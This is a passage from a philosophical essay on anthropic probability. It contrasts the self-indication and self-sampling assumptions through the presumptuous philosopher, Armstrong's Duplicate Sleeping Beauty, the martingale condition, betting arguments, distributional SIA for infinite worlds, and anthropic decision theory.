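In *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is the better theory and that the presumptuous philosopher is a bullet "we should consider biting". He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, which says that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers have accepted that conclusion because every way they found to avoid it led to something worse. Carlsmith admits SIA's result here is bad, but thinks SSA's results are worse.

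He gets one of them by changing a detail in Bostrom's case. Suppose Earth is at the exact center of the universe under both theories, and observers elsewhere can tell that they are not at the center. The extra observers in the larger universe could not be us, so SIA now gives even odds. SSA, with a reference class that includes all observers, favors the smaller universe by a trillion to one, because we would be a much smaller fraction of the observers in the larger one. In every version of the case, the odds under SIA and SSA differ by a factor of a trillion, and the details determine which of them agrees with the physicists. Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in *The unpresumptuous philosopher*. She pointed out that people usually criticize only SIA for this kind of overconfidence, though SSA leads to it just as much.

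Carlsmith also gives an example about the future. You are the only person in existence, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, a million more people will be created. Under SSA, with those people in your reference class, you should be almost certain of heads, because if the coin lands tails, you are very unlikely to be the first of a million and one people. He thinks being this confident about a fair coin that nobody has tossed is worse than being confident about cosmology.

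Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, describes a device that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. Suppose humanity will reach 200 trillion people if it survives the device and 200 billion if it does not. Under SSA, our early birth rank multiplies the 1 to 49 odds of a 47 by 1,000, which raises its probability to about 95%. Under SIA, the probability remains 2%.

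SIA can also depart from known chances, but about events that have already happened. Suppose a poker game a century ago would have led to many more people only if the players were dealt a run of royal flushes. SIA can make it likely that they were dealt those hands. Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because of the traces he left. A defender of SSA will reject the comparison, since she denies that her existence is a trace of a large population in the way that a Roman text is a trace of Caesar. The examples about the future are harder for her to dismiss. In those, a person knows the chance of an event and exactly where she is in time, and SSA implies that she should bet heavily against that chance.

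Carlsmith adds that nobody should be completely certain of SIA, so a real philosopher would have less extreme odds than the philosopher in the story. Losing the first bet should also make him doubt the theory he based it on. These points make the case less extreme, but they don't change what SIA itself implies.

### What the prior leaves open

Olum uses two experiments to reduce the dispute to one assumption, whether you were certain to be included. In both, an experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first, she picks everybody at random from a very large pool. Being picked favors tails by 100 to 1, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favors heads by 100 to 1, so you end at even odds. In the second, she makes sure to include you however the coin lands. Being included is then no evidence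 about the coin, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms leaves you 99% confident of heads.

Everybody should agree about both experiments and the factor of 100 from the room number. SIA treats being born like the random selection, and SSA treats it like the guaranteed place. Olum prefers the random version because everyone in it can reason the same way, whereas the guaranteed version gives you a special status that most of the thousand could not share.

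In these two cases, Armstrong's division between priors and updates therefore places the dispute between SSA and SIA in the priors, but does not settle it. It does answer the complaint that the presumptuous philosopher ignores experiments, since he responds to them exactly as the physicists do. It also shows that if the 200 billionth human is born and others follow, the smaller total will be ruled out under both SSA and SIA. But the objections to the philosopher and to the doomsday argument are no weaker when restated as objections to the priors behind them.

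Bostrom's own solution does not fit this division. He wants both to reject SIA and to avoid the doomsday argument. His simplest example works like the case of the two dark rooms. If a fair coin lands heads, a machine creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the black-bearded person. After an hour in the dark, the light comes on and each person sees his beard. Seeing a black beard lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3 under SSA with a fixed reference class, and from 2/3 to 1/2 under SIA. In *Observation Selection Theory*, he proposes that the reference class can change when the light comes on, so that a man who sees a black beard compares himself only with others who see the same. He can then give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after.

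Adelstein objects that views of this kind let confidence move in only one direction. In the dark, the man thinks there is a 1/4 chance that his beard is white, which would make him certain of heads. If it is black, his probability of heads stays at 1/2. His expected probability of heads after seeing his beard is therefore 5/8, although his probability now is 1/2. As long as he gives some chance to having a white beard, no prior can produce Bostrom's answers by Bayes' rule, because a black beard is certain on tails and less than certain on heads, so seeing one must make heads less probable. Bostrom's disagreement with both SSA and SIA over what the man should learn from his beard is therefore about updating.

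## The case that updating is in dispute too

People who keep a fixed reference class can also disagree about updating. The simplest disagreement is about whether a person's own existence is evidence.

### Existence as evidence

In 2021, Armstrong had already described SIA as mostly just Bayesian updating. He pointed out that if you have no exact duplicates, an outsider who asked whether you exist and heard that you do would make the same update as you.

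In a puzzle called the Sailor's Child, a sailor with girlfriends in Amsterdam and Boston tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random and has a child with her. If it lands tails, he has a child with each. You are the Amsterdam child, and you know the rules. An Amsterdam child had a 1/2 chance of existing on heads and was certain to exist on tails, so updating on your existence lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, which is the SIA answer. Under SSA, with the sailor's children as the reference class, the probability stays at 1/2, because a random child of his has an even chance of living in Amsterdam whichever way the coin landed. As Armstrong describes it, someone who uses SSA has left out an update.

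The same numbers also fit the description in terms of priors. Suppose you know only that you are one of the sailor's children. You give heads a probability of 1/3 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA, and neither changes when you learn that you live in Amsterdam. Under SIA, the factor of two in favor of tails is now part of your starting odds, because the sailor has twice as many children on tails. You can't tell which description is right from the arithmetic or from memory, since you had no opinion about the coin before you existed.

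Armstrong's rule holds only if we start from the beliefs of a person who already knows she exists. If we start from the plain prior over worlds, which an outsider could hold, a defender of SSA must explain why she doesn't count her own existence as evidence when the outsider would.

A reader objected that an outsider's update depends on how he learns about you. Armstrong gives an example in *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* (2026). If he goes to Amsterdam and finds a child of the sailor's there, he should give heads a probability of 1/3. If a friend searches both cities and brings him one child, who happens to be from Amsterdam, he should stay at 1/2, because the friend would have brought him a child however the coin landed. Armstrong replied to the reader that SIA matches an outsider who was always going to ask about you in particular.

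The Amsterdam child can agree with Armstrong in both situations if she uses SIA. When the friend presents her, she considers that he might have chosen her sibling if the coin had landed tails, and this moves her credence in heads from 1/3 back to 1/2. Under SSA the same evidence moves her from 1/2 to 2/3, and she disagrees with Armstrong in both situations even though they have the same information. The reader thought this was an advantage of SIA, since anyone who rejects SIA has to explain what the child knows that she cannot tell the outsider.

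Armstrong also argues that people should treat the survival of their ancestors, and even the origin of life, as ordinary evidence. In October 1962 the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov prevented his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. If it had fired, some people would still have been alive the next day and would have known that a war had begun. People who lived through that day should therefore update normally on seeing no war. Someone born later can talk to them, and two rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, so she should update as they did. Armstrong extends the argument to the time before people existed by imagining a machine in orbit that would have recorded whether life began. Like his story of the booby-trapped road, this argument does not settle which prior to use, so a defender of SSA can accept it.

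### Copying Sleeping Beauty

The choice between the two descriptions is harder when the person already existed and had an opinion about the coin, as in Armstrong's Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, also from 2026. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they move her to room 1. If it lands tails, they copy her and put one copy in room 1 and the other in room 2, which looks the same. Everyone wakes on Monday and learns her room number on Tuesday. Nobody loses memories, and everyone always knows what day it is.

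| Probability of heads | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday, room 1 | Tuesday, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

The SSA figures assume that the reference class contains all the copies of Beauty who exist at the time. When a woman learns on Tuesday that she is in room 1, her odds of heads double under both theories, as they did when the light came on in the two dark rooms. But between Sunday and Monday, when all she does is wake up as she knew she would, her odds of heads halve under SIA and stay the same under SSA.

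Armstrong uses this case to prove that two attractive principles conflict. One is the martingale condition, that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later. The other is a rule he calls simple Bayes. When you know which observer you are in each world, you update the prior over worlds on the existence of someone with your history. On Sunday there is one Beauty in either world, so simple Bayes gives heads a probability of 1/2. On Tuesday both worlds contain exactly one woman who has seen that she is in room 1, so her probability of heads is also 1/2. Only the tails world contains a woman in room 2, so her probability of heads is 0.

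Now let p be the probability Beauty gives on Sunday to finding herself in room 1. The martingale condition requires that

1/2 = p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 0.

This is true only if p is 1. Beauty would have to be certain that she will never see room 2, although she may well wake up there. No choice of probability for Monday can remove the contradiction, because it already exists between Sunday and Tuesday.

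Armstrong explains in *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* that an outsider has no such problem. The outsider is certain that someone will see room 1 and gives a probability of 1/2 to someone seeing room 2. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because both events can happen. Beauty expects to see exactly one room number, so her two probabilities must add up to 1.

SIA satisfies simple Bayes on Sunday and Tuesday but violates the martingale condition when Beauty wakes on Monday. SSA satisfies the martingale condition throughout but violates simple Bayes on Tuesday. Armstrong also considers a version of SIA that counts the complete lives Beauty might go on to have, one on heads and two on tails. This version satisfies the martingale condition, but it requires her to give a fair coin a 1/3 chance of heads before the toss. Bostrom's changing reference class would give heads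 a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday in room 1, which violates the martingale condition between Monday and Tuesday, as it did in the case of the beards.

This is a counterexample to the rule in *Anthropics over-simplified* that updates work the same way for all anthropic probabilities. A defender of the rule could call the SIA figure of 1/3 a new prior for Monday. That is reasonable when the machine creates people from nothing, because they had no earlier opinion. But Beauty had an opinion on Sunday, and she can't get from it to 1/3 by Bayes' rule. The defender could make the adjustment on Sunday instead, but only by accepting the strange probability for the untossed coin.

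Armstrong attributes the contradiction to the act of copying, not the presence of duplicates. There would be no contradiction if a different woman appeared in room 2, or if Beauty gave birth to someone there overnight. Merging two copies into one would cause the same problem in reverse. He also points out that, under SIA, copying lets Beauty manipulate her own future beliefs. If she arranges for tails to produce a billion copies, she knows in advance that she will wake up almost certain of tails, even though her choice doesn't affect the coin.

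One reader described a similar problem that doesn't involve copying. If a coin lands tails, Beauty receives a false memory of being asked for the probability of heads and answering. If it lands heads, someone really asks her. Before she answers, she remembers the question but no answer, so she can be certain of heads. After she answers, her memories are the same as if the coin had landed tails, so she can no longer be certain. Armstrong accepted the example but regards false memories as another way of not knowing exactly who you are.

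### Is simple Bayes the same as Bayes' rule?

Several readers rejected simple Bayes. One let t be the probability of tails on Monday, then updated by Bayes' rule on learning that the room is room 1, which is certain on heads and has probability 1/2 on tails. The probability of tails becomes t/(2 − t), which is 1/3 if t is 1/2, so the probability of heads is 2/3. Armstrong's figure of 1/2 requires t to be 2/3 before the update, and the reader wanted to know where that value came from.

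Armstrong replied that simple Bayes uses different evidence, namely that someone with this history exists. This is usually equivalent to "I have this history", but not after copying, because on tails someone was certain to see room 1, while Beauty herself might not have. The reader concluded that simple Bayes needed another name and that nobody had to give up Bayes' rule. In his view, the old dispute was about whether finding out who you are gives you information.

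Simple Bayes is an additional principle, and Armstrong's proof does not refute Bayes' rule. Armstrong wants the principle because he thinks a person's probabilities should not depend on when she starts to think about anthropics, or on who she could have been once she knows she is not that person. SSA can meet the first requirement. If the reference class always includes both copies, a woman in room 1 gets 2/3 even if she never considered the coin before Tuesday. But to get this answer she must keep counting the woman in room 2, whom she knows she is not. Someone who finds this acceptable has no reason to adopt simple Bayes.

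Other readers gave up the martingale condition instead. One suggested that Beauty learns something on Monday because she no longer knows who she is. Armstrong answered with a case in which experimenters move a sleeping person to a randomly chosen room without copying her. She too loses track of where she is, but her probabilities still satisfy the martingale condition.

Another reader compared Beauty to Rory, who faces a coin toss and a 75% chance of death before she learns the result if it lands heads. She gives tails a probability of 50% now, but she will give it 80% if she is still alive to ask. Nobody finds this troubling. Armstrong's reply was that death is one of Rory's possible futures and belongs in the average. She has a 5/8 chance of surviving to give heads a probability of 1/5, and a 3/8 chance of dying, which happens only on heads. The average is

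5/8 × 1/5 + 3/8 × 1 = 1/2.

Beauty has no future of that kind, since she is certain to wake.

She would have one if the experimenters also copied her on heads and deleted one copy before it woke. Waking would then be evidence for tails, because half of the copies on heads never wake. The move from 1/2 to 1/3 would satisfy the martingale condition. The same reader thought that making a copy and deleting it before it observes anything must be equivalent to making no copy, and that this was more fundamental than the martingale condition. Armstrong agreed "about 75%". He considers the equivalence a strong argument for SIA, but thinks supporters of SIA will find it more convincing than others will.

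Philosophers still disagree about whether waking up is evidence in the original puzzle. "Lewisian halfers", who follow David Lewis, keep the probability of heads at 1/2 when Beauty wakes. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams. While she dreams, the probability of heads is 1/2. Then someone wakes her, and updating on having been woken today lowers the probability below 1/2. Ackermans reaches this result using only principles that Lewisian halfers accept, but needs two further assumptions to get exactly 1/3.

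### Betting before and after the copying

People often defend the martingale condition by showing that anyone who violates it will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. A commenter on *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* argued that Beauty must violate it to avoid such a loss. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $6 on heads and wins $7 on tails. On Monday he offers each woman who wakes a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $4 on tails. The experimenters copy him along with Beauty, so he knows no more than she does, and all winnings and losses go to a shared account.

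If Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on both days, she expects to gain fifty cents from each bet. But if the coin lands tails, two women take the Monday bet and lose $8 between them. The account loses a dollar whichever way the coin lands. With the SIA probability of 1/3, each woman expects to lose a dollar on the Monday bet and refuses it.

This argument assumes that each copy considers only the effects of her own bet. If she reasons that the other copy will choose as she does, she will count a loss of $8 on tails and refuse the bet even if she gives tails a probability of 1/2. The explainer *Anthropics* notes that SIA itself leads to guaranteed losses when a person reasons as if she controls all her copies. Suppose the Sunday bet wins $7 on heads and loses $6 on tails, and the Monday bet loses $8 on heads and wins each copy $2.50 on tails. Someone who uses SIA and includes both copies'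 winnings will accept both bets and lose $1 either way, because she counts the second copy twice, in the probability and in the payoff.

So the betting argument supports SIA only when combined with a particular theory of choice. Armstrong agreed with the commenter about the bets, but took them as support for his older view that decision theory is more fundamental than probability.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also thinks that the standard Bayesian rule for learning is "clearly inadequate" for beliefs about who one is or what time it is. He and Chris Meacham arrived at the same replacement. Schwarz showed that, under the usual idealized conditions, only people who follow it are safe from a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss. He and Meacham therefore propose changing the updating rule, which a different prior could not achieve.

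### Infinite worlds

SIA runs into trouble in an infinite universe even without copying. If two worlds each contain infinitely many people who could be you, the ratio of their populations is undefined. If every possible observation also occurs infinitely often in both, counting the people who have seen what you see never gives you a reason to change your odds, so you can never learn anything. Armstrong notes the irony that people often use SIA to argue that the universe is infinite.

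His solution, distributional SIA, replaces the count of people with a probability distribution over the types of person you might be in each world. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the types in world w, the weight of the world is

P(w) / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

With k equally likely types, the sum is 1/k, so the weight is k times the prior, as in ordinary SIA. Suppose there are infinitely many galaxies, each with a room 1 and a room 2, and a fair coin is tossed once for all of them. On heads, a person is put in every room 1, and on tails, a person is put in every room. If the types are the room numbers, tails gets twice the weight of heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Ordinary SIA gives no answer in this case, because there are infinitely many people either way.

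The method requires choosing the types, their probabilities, and when to adjust the weights. Suppose a world has three types, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Adjusting immediately multiplies the world's prior by 8/3. If you then learn whether you are the first type, Bayes' rule halves this factor to 4/3 either way. If you learn the answer before adjusting, the factor is 1 if you are the first type and 2 if you are not.

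Armstrong proved that delaying the adjustment makes no difference on average, but it can change the result in a particular case. After the adjustment, all updating follows Bayes' rule, which fits his 2020 post. But in distributional SIA, unlike ordinary SIA, the final probabilities can depend on where a person draws the line between the prior and the updates.

### Different questions, and what to do about them

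Armstrong has also argued that SSA and SIA do not really contradict each other, because they correctly answer different questions. In *Anthropic probabilities* he imagines repeating an experiment many times, each with an equal chance of producing a small universe with one copy of you or a large one with many. If the large one has two, then two-thirds of all your copies live in large universes, which is the SIA probability, and half of the universes are large, which is the SSA probability. He later said that the presumptuous philosopher can be right in a similar sense, because if the philosopher's exact copies across all the possible universes guessed that they lived in the larger kind, only about one in a trillion would be wrong.

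Armstrong's third question is what proportion of the universes that contain an exact copy of you are large. The answer corresponds to a theory called full non-indexical conditioning, in which people update on the existence of someone with exactly their experiences, even when they have duplicates. Suppose each copy now watches a series of fair coin tosses of her own, and let q be the chance that a particular copy sees exactly the sequence you saw. A small universe contains such a copy with probability q, and a large one with probability

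1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q².

The odds of large to small are therefore (2 − q):1. They are 1:1 before any tosses, 1.5:1 after one and almost 2:1 after ten, whatever the results. Under SSA, with all the copies in the reference class, the odds stay at 1:1, and under SIA they stay at 2:1. Someone who uses full non-indexical conditioning updates on tosses that have nothing to do with the size of the universe, and she knows beforehand that her odds will shift toward the large one.

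Armstrong described this inconsistency in 2019 and mentioned that SIA has a similar one when the number of copies changes, so he knew of exceptions when he wrote the 2020 post. These exceptions may be among the unlikely scenarios that his footnote about over-simplification leaves out.

Since several questions each have a correct answer, a person needs a way to decide which question matters to her. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposed finding the right decision directly, without first calculating anthropic probabilities. He found that the decision depends on whether the copies are selfish or care about each other.

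His later posts apply this to probability itself, by treating a stated probability as a decision that earns a score for accuracy. A common penalty is the square of the error. If Beauty plans on Sunday to state a probability h for heads on Monday, each woman's penalty will be (1 − h)² on heads and h² on tails. Adding the penalties of all the copies gives an expected total of

½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h²,

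which is smallest when h is 1/3. If she averages over the copies instead, the factor of 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2. The same method gives 1/2 for a woman in room 1 on Tuesday if Beauty adds the penalties, and 2/3 if she averages them. These are the SIA and SSA figures in the table.

Beauty can make this plan on Sunday without changing her mind about the coin. If she adds up the penalties, she plans to say 1/3 for heads on Monday because a wrong answer on tails is penalized twice, not because waking up will teach her anything. For the same reason, she plans to say that tails is almost certain if tails produces a billion copies. On this view, she is no longer manipulating her beliefs about a past event.

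But she still has to choose between adding and averaging, and the choice depends on how much she cares about each copy's accuracy. A commenter called this kind of choice "irretrievably subjective" and thought people should learn to accept it. Armstrong replied that this was roughly his own view.
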